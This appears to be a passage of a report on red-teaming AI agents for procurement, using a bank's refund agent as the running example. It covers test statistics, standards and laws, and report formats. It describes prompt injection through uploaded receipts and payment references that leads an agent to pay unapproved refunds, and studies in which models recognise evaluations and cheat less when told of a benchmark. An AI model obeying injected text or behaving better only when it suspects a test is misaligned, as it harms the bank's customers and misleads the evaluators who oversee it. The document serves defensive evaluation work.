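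Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The study drew 392 responses per goal with the new method and picked the most promising, but got only one final response per goal with the established method. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a model that had looked relatively safe in another published comparison. By asking 50 times at a setting that makes responses very random, they got a harmful response for 83% of the goals. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated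 tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal in ranking when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. One attack went from leading another by 32 percentage points to trailing it by 50.

The list of goals can spoil a comparison too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from the published comparison and found some that broke no sensible policy, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A model that answers a request that breaks no policy gets a bad score for behaving properly. In the bank's case, a tester who counted every refund as a successful attack would penalise the agent for paying refunds that the bank owed.

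Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it misses more successes on one and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen in practice, as when two judges in an earlier study often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. They also want a written threat model that defines success, the range of goals and the attacker's resources.

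Red teaming that only looks for examples of failure doesn't need to produce comparable estimates. An unapproved £5,000 refund is worth knowing about however rarely it happens, and developers can fix the fault without a comparable estimate of how often it occurs.

Official guidance published in 2026 does not yet cover red-team statistics. NIST's AI 800-3 deals with benchmarks, and so does its draft companion, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. A bank can borrow the statistical methods, but for now it has to write its own rules for comparing vendors.

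### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, ran the test.

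A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect them to do better if they were behaving well because they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A wrong description of the purpose moved performance in the opposite direction from a correct one.

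A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task in which models could cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating on a task, not resistance to an attacker.

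Developers' reports don't settle this question for a buyer. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much or in which direction the model's behaviour changed.

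Testers can estimate a judge's errors from labelled replies and correct for them, but they can't do the same here because nobody knows the direction of the error for a given product. Adding more prompts won't help much either. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, all the results depend on that strategy. The correlation between prompts in the earlier formula could then be close to 1.

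The bank can at least make its test harder to recognise by including realistic customer histories and ordinary transactions alongside the attacks. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with logs from real use. Some of the agent's suspicion may carry over to real attacks, since a thief's message can look as odd as a tester's, but the bank can't rely on this.

### What a low rate allows the buyer to conclude

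Suppose the refund agent has been tested with 300 varied, roughly independent attempts, none of which succeeded, and the bank has checked the ledger. The bank can conclude that attempts of the same kind, by attackers of similar skill, against the same version of the system, probably succeed less than 1% of the time. If its monitoring would let 2,000 such attempts through in a year, up to about 20 could produce bad refunds. If the payment system limits each refund to £100, the bank would lose at most about £2,000, which it may well accept. A 1% success rate would be hard to accept for an agent that could disclose a patient's psychiatric records.

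The result is much weaker evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates how far a clean run of 520 prompts should shift a buyer's belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only about 1.3, so a buyer who was undecided before the test should still be nearly undecided. For failures that would be catastrophic even at one in a million, Kaur concludes that no test of feasible size could provide enough evidence by counting clean results. The bank would need other evidence, such as proof that the agent's login lacks permission to make the dangerous payment.

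Skilled testers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of weak systems and only 10% of strong ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a strong system as against a weak one. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would provide at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team broke 90% of both, a failed campaign would not help distinguish them. The bank should ask how the same testers fared against other systems, including some with known weaknesses, because a team that has never broken anything would probably give a weak system a clean report too.

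An attacker who finds a method that works can succeed far more often than the average rate, even if that average is reliable. In the test with 40 goals, 3% of all attempts succeeded, but 18 of the 25 attempts at the worst goal did (72%). A thief who found that goal would have no reason to try the other 39. The bank could accept the 3% as accurate for the test and still refuse to launch the agent until the vendor had repaired that weakness and the testers had attacked it again.

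## How is a test specified, and what do standards and AI laws require?

Before anyone attacks the refund agent, the bank and the vendor need to agree on a *test plan*, which sets the rules of the test. The figures in this plan are examples, and a bank with more at stake would choose stricter ones.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System boundary and versions | The model, instructions, refund tool, access to customer records, receipt reader, filters and payment limits, each with a version number and date |
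| Threat model | A dishonest customer in the chat, and an outsider who hides text in receipts or payment references |
| Harms that count as failure | Critical: a refund above £100 without staff approval, a refund to the wrong person, disclosure of another customer's data. Minor: disclosure of the agent's instructions |
| Tester access | Twenty customer accounts, the agent's instructions, a list of its tools and a description of its filters, but no view inside the model |
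| Time and budget | Four testers for ten working days, and £5,000 of computing for automated attacks |
| Turns and attempts | Up to 30 messages per conversation, and 300 attempts at each critical harm, using as many different ideas as possible |
| Pass criteria | No critical harm, the instructions disclosed in at most 5% of attempts to obtain them, and at least 98% of 500 genuine requests handled correctly |
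| Stopping rule | Testers use all their time even if they succeed early. The vendor gets at most two retests, and the report covers every round |
| Live data | A copy of the system with realistic invented customers and a ledger that moves no money |

### What the testers attack

Recording version numbers keeps a vendor from testing one product and selling another. If the vendor replaces the language model on the sixth day, the first five days of results describe an agent that nobody will use. The plan should require the vendor to freeze the versions or restart the count after a change. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers log changes to system prompts (a vendor's standing instructions to a model) and to other settings. The bank can ask for this log at the start and end of the test.

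The threat model describes the attackers that the testers imitate. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, helps in writing one because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The example leaves out dishonest bank staff and anyone who tampered with the model's training data, and the report should mention both omissions. Some omissions would make the test nearly worthless. For example, if the plan left out payment references, the agent could pass even though any stranger might be able to send it instructions by making a one-penny transfer.

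The harms listed in a test specification have to be observable events, such as a payment in the ledger or a disclosure that two reviewers can find in the transcripts. A vaguer item, such as "the agent behaves inappropriately", would leave the vendor and the testers arguing about the result.

### How hard the testers try

Giving testers more access can make up for a shortage of time. A thief may spend months working out how the filters behave, while the testers have ten days, so describing the filters to them makes the test more realistic. It can also raise the attack success rate considerably, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON.

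Four people working for ten days have about 300 hours, enough for 600 half-hour conversations at most. The plan calls for 900 attempts at the three critical harms, so the rest must be automated. Whether this is enough effort depends on what a real attacker could gain, which may be far more than £100 if a gang can repeat the theft across many accounts.

Testers should also spread the attempts over several days. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible in an audit. They suggest running the test repeatedly to get an approximate value. The bank should keep its monitoring on during the test, recording alarms without blocking the testers. The report can then give both the total number of successes and the number before the first alarm.

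### When the agent passes

A pass criterion can accept an agent that fails too often or reject one that rarely fails, and the bank can calculate the chance of each before the test. Suppose that none of 300 independent attempts at a critical harm may succeed. By the rule of three, an agent that fails once in 100 attempts would rarely pass, but one that fails once in 200 would still pass 22% of the time. An agent that fails only once in 1,000 attempts would be rejected 26% of the time, or 59% if it had that failure rate for all three critical harms. The bank might reasonably allow one or two bad refunds of £150 and no disclosures of customers' data. But it has to decide that before it sees the results, because afterwards the vendor will have a reason to argue that a successful attempt didn't count.

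The limit on retests prevents a vendor from passing by repeating the test until it gets lucky. Suppose the agent fails once in 200 attempts on average and the vendor's repairs do nothing. If the vendor can take the test five times, it has a 72% chance of completing all 300 attempts without a failure at least once. A report that described only the last round would look the same as one for an agent that passed the first time.

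### Safe handling of live data

Testing on a copy of the system protects customers, but the copy may differ from the live system. For example, the live agent's login might give access to more records than the copy's. The bank can check for such differences with a short second test on the live system, using staff members' own accounts and £1 refunds, with a named person who can stop the test at any time.

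Everyone whose system the testers attack needs to agree in writing, because in many countries an unauthorised attack on a computer is a crime. This may include the model developer, whose terms of use may forbid attacks. The test transcripts need protection because they contain working attacks and perhaps personal data. The test plan should state who may read them and when the tester will delete them.

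### What the standards say about testing

Standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Most standards are voluntary, so a "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Certification needs requirements that an outside body can check, so a document that contains only recommendations can't be used for certification.

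ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, 2025) contains requirements and guidance. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers identify the system's risks and choose tests to match, including specialist tests of data quality and of the model itself. The older series also has templates for test documents. The bank could use the test plan template, but it is meant for software in general and won't prompt the bank to describe an attacker. An auditor could check whether a vendor's testing followed TS 42119-2, but this would assess the vendor's working methods, not how well the refund agent resists attack.

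Two further parts of the series deal with red teaming, and both are unfinished. Part 7, ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, will give guidance for all types of AI system on identifying risks, planning and carrying out assessments, and reporting findings. It entered the work programme in April 2025, and ISO/IEC still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Singapore proposed Part 8, which covers generative AI. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026 and that the proposal's aims include making test results more comparable.

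Comparability may be hard to achieve under the proposal, because ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* is to be a qualitative specification that leaves out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. It covers only red teaming by prompts, not attacks such as data poisoning, and only systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots and summarisers. The refund agent takes in text, but its most serious failures are payments, so a buyer would have to extend the method to the agent's tools.

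ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, has the most direct requirements for buyers and sellers. In its terms, the model developer and the vendor are both *developers*, and the bank is a *system operator*. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment. System operators must also test before deployment, with the developers' support, so a bank that claims to follow the standard can't rely entirely on the vendor's tests. Developers and system operators must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use.

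Many of the provisions that would make this testing credible are only recommendations. ETSI EN 304 223 recommends that developers and operators use independent testers with relevant skills, and that developers share their findings with operators. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It does require developers to tell operators about any security threat they can't resolve. A vendor could therefore meet every requirement in the standard without giving a bank its red-team report, as long as it disclosed the threats it couldn't resolve. A bank that wants the report should require it in the contract. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, suggests using the standard in supplier requirements and procurement.

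Australia's standard for its own government agencies makes a similar distinction. Under *Test for safety, robustness, and reliability*, agencies must test their systems with incorrect or harmful inputs, but red teaming is only recommended. An agency could meet the requirement with a fixed list of such inputs and no attacker who adapts.

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, suggests red teaming as one of many ways to manage risk, and AI 100-2 defines terms. Its draft on evaluation practices, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. NIST is now paying more attention to agents. In a Federal Register notice (2026), it requested evidence on the security of AI agents by 9 March, partly to inform future guidelines, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that NIST had started an initiative on agent standards. NIST also has an agreement with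 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. This may matter sooner for public bodies.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* is closer to a working manual. It divides a test into the model, its implementation, the surrounding system and its behaviour in use, which roughly matches the system boundary in the bank's plan. The guide is free and advisory, and OWASP does not certify products against it.

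| Document | Status | Force | Can a body certify against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Requirements and guidance on testing | It could check the testing process, but not the product's resistance |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | In development | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative AI | Working-group draft | Requirements and guidance planned | Not yet |
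| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Requirements and recommendations | In principle, since it has requirements that an assessor can check |
| NIST AI 600-1 and AI 100-2 | Published | Suggested actions and vocabulary | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft issued for comment in early 2026 | Voluntary practices | No |
| OWASP guide | Published | Advice | No |

ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British trade association techUK, described it as still in development in January 2026. A vendor that advertises a certificate against EN 304 223 should therefore be able to show which assessment method the certifier used.

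### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used to judge whether a person is creditworthy, decide who is eligible for public benefits or sort emergency patients by urgency. They also include some AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The bank's credit-scoring system would be covered, but an agent that only handles refunds probably wouldn't be, so the bank can't count on this part of the Act for evidence about that agent.

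Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names several kinds of attack, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it doesn't prescribe red teaming. Article 9 requires the *provider*, usually the vendor, to test the system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The law thus requires something like the pass criteria in the bank's plan, but the provider chooses the thresholds.

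These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 should ask when the vendor first put it on the market, because the answer may decide whether the testing duty applies.

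The standard meant to support Article 15, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), is still a draft. It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. It also covers prompt injection, including attacks typed in by the user ("direct prompt injection"), which overlap with what others call jailbreaks.

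CEN-CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. But the sections on red-team testing and acceptance criteria both fit on a single page, so they probably describe how to set a threshold without specifying one. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may also use another, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

Vendors have a second route to compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products. The European Union confirms that a high-risk system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under that law covers the Article 15 requirements. A buyer should ask which route the vendor took, since the tests may differ.

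The AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring. The resulting declaration is a first-party statement in ISO/IEC's terms, and a provider can issue it without having an outside tester attack the product.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The developer of the model underneath the refund agent may have its own obligations. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. These are large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, and do not include a £5,000 refund to a stranger.

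The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, and they normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. The Code is therefore stronger than most of the standards in specifying who should test, but it covers only the model and not the vendor's tools and permissions.

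The obligations on these developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's availability. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The July amendments also widened the AI Office's role by making it solely responsible for supervising most systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model. EU rules allow it to order access to such a system, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. The refund agent's vendor bought its model from another company, so national authorities still supervise the agent. If the bank had bought a similar agent from the model developer, the AI Office would probably supervise the developer, while the bank would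 still answer to national authorities for how it used the agent.

### Which documents reach the buyer

The Act creates a good deal of evidence about testing, but most of it goes to the authorities.

| Document | What it contains about testing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | The robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect | The buyer |
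| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Test procedures, logs, and dated and signed test reports | Authorities on request, and the outside assessor if there is one |
| Technical documentation of a systemic-risk model | A description of internal or external adversarial testing | The AI Office on request |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Capabilities and limitations, with no duty to include red-team results | The vendor |
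| Model report under the Code of Practice | The developer's risk assessment and safeguards | The AI Office, with a public summary where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Decisions by the AI Office that find a breach or make a company's commitments binding | The main content of the decision and any penalty | The public |

The second row is the most useful to a buyer. The vendor of a credit-scoring system will have to keep signed test reports, so a bank would only be asking for a copy, and the vendor couldn't claim that producing one is too much work. Inspections help buyers less, because the European Union may use information it gathers through the AI Office's powers only for the purposes of the Act. A buyer might therefore learn nothing about an investigation until it ends in a published decision.

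Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also give its provider the information and technical access the provider needs, under a written agreement. The July amendments made breaches of this duty finable. This should help vendors get information from their suppliers, but the bank still has to get it from the vendor.

### State laws in the United States

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a legal reason to test their AI systems. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. An internal review can also support the defence if the company substantially complies with NIST's voluntary AI 600-1 guidance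 or another recognised framework.

The defence removes one argument against red teaming, that a written record of its own violations makes a company easier to sue. But it doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be, and a brief test that found the violation would apparently qualify. It also has little relevance to the refund agent, because the banned uses don't include letting thieves take money through a badly protected agent. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, had a similar but narrower defence for companies that found and cured a violation and also followed a recognised risk framework. Legislators later postponed that law.

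California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A bank can read these summaries without requesting access, but like the European model reports, they concern much larger dangers than refund fraud.

### Attacker effort and pass thresholds

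None of the published standards or laws sets how many days the bank's testers should spend or how many successful attacks are too many. Leaving out a pass threshold is probably right, because an acceptable rate depends on the harm and any universal figure would soon be out of date. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 would have met a fixed 1% threshold against the earlier Shade attacker and failed it badly against the stronger one.

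Leaving out the attacker's effort is harder to defend. Working days, skills, knowledge of the system and computing budget can be described in common terms, and schemes that certify the security of other products have long graded attackers by such factors. Without a required minimum effort, the vendor that tests least has the best chance of a clean report. Suppose two vendors sell the same agent, which fails on average once in 200 attempts. A vendor that makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of finding no failures, compared with 22% for one that makes 300. Both can truthfully say they tested before release, as EN 304 223 requires.

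ISO/IEC could address this in Part 7 by recommending that every red-team report state the effort in a fixed format, without setting a minimum. Part 7 is guidance, so it cannot make this a requirement. The European draft is more promising because it already has a section on the attacker's knowledge and will carry legal weight if the Official Journal cites it.

For now, the bank can set the testing effort itself. If it sends the same test plan to every bidder for the refund-agent contract and has the same testers carry it out, it can compare the results. This takes forty working days of testing per bidder, so it would make sense only for the last two or three still being considered.

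## What should a test report tell the buyer?

After testing the refund agent, the testers know what they tried, what worked and how well the vendor's fixes held up, but the bank knows only what others share with it. If the vendor commissioned the test, the vendor can give the bank anything from a one-page letter to a live demonstration.

| Evidence | What the bank can conclude | What remains open |
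|---|---|---|
| One-page attestation | A named firm tested a named product at about a stated date | What the testers found, and whether anyone repaired it |
| Executive summary | Roughly how many findings there were at each severity, and the tester's overall opinion | How hard the testers tried, and how they counted successes |
| Full report under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the methods and effort support the results, finding by finding | Whether the report matches what happened |
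| Raw logs | Whether the counts are right and the judge marked replies correctly | Whether the logs are complete |
| Supervised rerun of selected tests | Whether those attacks work on the version the bank will use | How the agent handles attacks that nobody selected |

Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* is an attestation for an AI sales product called "AI SDR - Qualified". According to its public description, it covers only the tests performed and their scope, and omits details of vulnerabilities and findings. Salesforce says it resolves flaws under its corporate policy, and that readers can find a review of that process in its SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of the company's controls. This is candid, and it might be enough for a low-risk purchase. But a bank couldn't learn from it whether anyone had manipulated the product into doing something harmful,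 or even whether the testers attacked the AI's behaviour as well as the software around it. The listing dates the report to 8 December 2025, so a buyer reading it a year later should also ask which model the product used at the time of the report.

An executive summary adds results, but the vendor may have written it, so the bank should ask for the tester's own version. A specialist at the bank can use the full report to judge whether the testers made a serious attempt to break the system, so the full report is the minimum for an agent that can move money.

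Logs let the bank check the report's results. It could draw 50 attempts at random, read them and compare its own verdicts with the judge's. AIUC advised the FSB that firms should rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and resulting actions, and treat a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified. Numbering the attempts consecutively and comparing the total with the agent's activity records would make it harder for a vendor to leave out unfavorable ones.

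In a supervised rerun, the bank should choose the attacks and run each one many times. An attack that still works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a single failed attempt shows very little.

### What a usable report contains

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government staff propose a minimum for any AI evaluation report: its purpose, its method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A red-team report needs more, because the product usually changes during the work. The bank should expect to find:

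- the system boundary, with version numbers and the dates on which testers attacked each version
- the testers' access, including anything they asked for and didn't get
- the methods, and how many attempts were manual, automated, single-message or multi-turn
- the effort, in working days and computing cost, and the testers' relevant experience
- the denominator behind every percentage, including any attempts the testers discarded and why
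- the rule for deciding that an attempt succeeded, with the judge's version, instructions and measured errors
- every finding with its severity, even if the vendor repaired it the same afternoon
- each repair, and the results of every retest
- the risks that somebody has accepted, with that person's name and an expiry date
- what the testers did not cover
- who paid for the test, and who could change the report before the bank saw it

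*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, is a good model for reporting how success was defined and how much effort the attacks took. The red teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed answers to all eight target queries. A response counted as a success if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earned. To measure effort, the researchers used participants' own reports of development time and counted a participant's queries only if the filter refused more than 5% of them, because the other participants might have been using their access for something else.

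Readers can disagree with these choices because the researchers disclosed them. For example, the 5% rule could exclude queries from someone skilled enough to rarely trigger the filter. A buyer who saw only the total number of queries could not notice this.

### One finding on the refund agent

A completed finding might look like this. The figures are invented, and the entry describes the attack's design but leaves out its wording.

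| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding 3 | Text in an uploaded receipt makes the agent pay a refund above £100 without staff approval |
| Severity | Critical under the test plan |
| Version and dates | Agent 2.4, attacked 5–16 October 2026 |
| Attacker | A dishonest customer, or an outsider whose receipt an honest customer uploads |
| Attempts | 300 at this harm, 100 of them through receipts. Nine succeeded, all through receipts, using 2 of the 20 receipt ideas tried |
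| Evidence | Nine ledger entries of £140 to £640, which two reviewers matched to transcripts |
| Detection | Monitoring raised its first alarm after the fourth payment |
| Cause | The agent obeyed text in the receipt, and the payment system did not check for approval |
| First repair, 21 October | The payment system rejects any single refund above £100 without approval |
| First retest | The nine original attacks failed. In 300 new attempts, two obtained several smaller refunds on one order, totalling more than £100 |
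| Second repair, 28 October | The limit applies to the total refunded on an order |
| Second retest | All 11 earlier attacks and 300 new attempts failed. The agent handled 492 of 500 genuine requests correctly |
| Remaining risk | The agent still obeys some text in receipts and may pay undeserved refunds of up to £100 per order. The bank's head of payments accepted this until 31 March 2027 |
| Not covered | Receipts in languages other than English |

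An executive summary could truthfully reduce this to "one critical finding, remediated". The bank would then not know that the first repair failed, that the agent still follows instructions in receipts, or that the bank's own monitoring, which only the bank can fix, missed three payments.

The entry also gives both denominators, so the bank can see that the attack success rate was 3% overall but 9% through receipts.

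### Why software severity scores fit badly

Security teams commonly grade software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack needs, and how much it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Much of this fits Finding 3 poorly because the attack works only some of the time, the harm depends on a limit in another system, and a patch that blocks one wording may leave the weakness in place. A jailbreak that produces dangerous medical advice may not damage any computer.

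Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had three AI models score 56 attacks on language models using CVSS and three other established systems, then averaged the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning. The attacks ranged from jailbreaks to poisoned training data, yet the scores varied little. Averaging may have removed some of the variation, and the study rated attacks in general, not their effects on particular products. The results are still a fair reason to avoid using these scores to decide which AI flaw to repair first.

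Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced new categories for AI flaws, adapting the company's own severity scale. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is rated Critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything and Important if they do.

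Microsoft's scale is simple and sensible, but it doesn't cover everything the bank cares about. A customer who tricks the agent into paying him an undeserved refund harms no other user. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and only decides whether to investigate it. It also doesn't count extracting a system's instructions as a vulnerability, whereas the bank's plan treats that as a minor harm. A vendor using Microsoft's scale could therefore leave such a disclosure out of its report in good faith.

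OWASP has proposed a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, that starts from the CVSS score and adds to it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026 and describes it as a joint publication with AIUC-1, AIUC's certification standard. The formula is:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, each of which the assessor marks as 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if criminals already use the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

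In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. B is 2.1 and F is 6.5, so the score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 7.1, which counts as High. Most of this score comes from the agent's powers. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting those powers instead of concentrating on the flaw, which is good advice for the refund agent too.

The scores themselves are less useful for ranking. OWASP's ten worked examples have initial CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores all fall between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed weak safeguards, which partly explains why the final scores are so close together.

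The choice of M can also outweigh all the other factors in the score. With M at 0.67, no score can exceed 6.7, so every finding is Medium at worst, however much harm it could do. The score for OWASP's most basic example, an agent that an attacker uses to attack internal systems, would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP allows an M of 0.67 only for safeguards that someone has validated, and calls the value provisional. A bank that receives a reduced score should ask to see the retest that justified the reduction.

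A different approach is to grade what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale based on whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it expanded the agent's privileges. The paper applies the scale to four models and two defences in a simulated workplace. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let data leak to another party through a tool it didn't filter. Grading requires only the log of the agent's actions, so a bank could apply the scale to a vendor's existing records. However, the scale comes from one researcher and one set of tasks, and its three criteria don't include the amount of money lost.

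None of these schemes can measure how much a £640 refund matters to the bank. The ranking should follow the bank's own definitions in the test plan, and the report should give the facts behind any score: what happened, how often, who could do it and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Proposals for common reporting

Three vendors bidding for the refund contract may supply reports in three formats, each omitting different information. Several groups have proposed a common format.

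*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers' reports on new models. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. An assessor gives each criterion full, half or no credit, based only on information in the report itself. For full credit, developers must state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test.

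Both rules would suit a red-team report, but STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming. A STREAM score also reflects only the quality of the reporting, so a developer that clearly describes a bad test can score well.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) helped write the standard and then applied it, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how the developer had prompted the model, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and developers may have improved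 their reporting since.

One of the cases shows why method details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later used their recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

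The evidence package that AIUC proposed to the FSB is closer to what a bank needs, because it follows one deployment through to a decision. It includes test methods, findings and retests, as well as prohibited uses, the owner of each control, exceptions with expiry dates, monitoring thresholds and the final decision to approve, restrict or reject. AIUC suggests keeping one body of evidence and giving boards, supervisors, auditors and technical staff different levels of detail from it. AIUC offered the package as an illustration and did not ask the FSB to prescribe it.

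Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, went further and tried out a prototype. An assessor interviews everyone from executives to end-users, collects data, code and documents, and grades each stage of the system's life. The report then gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. inadequate access to perform the evaluation
2. adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations
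3. adequate access and baseline compliance, but no evidence of best practice
4. adequate access and compliance with best practice

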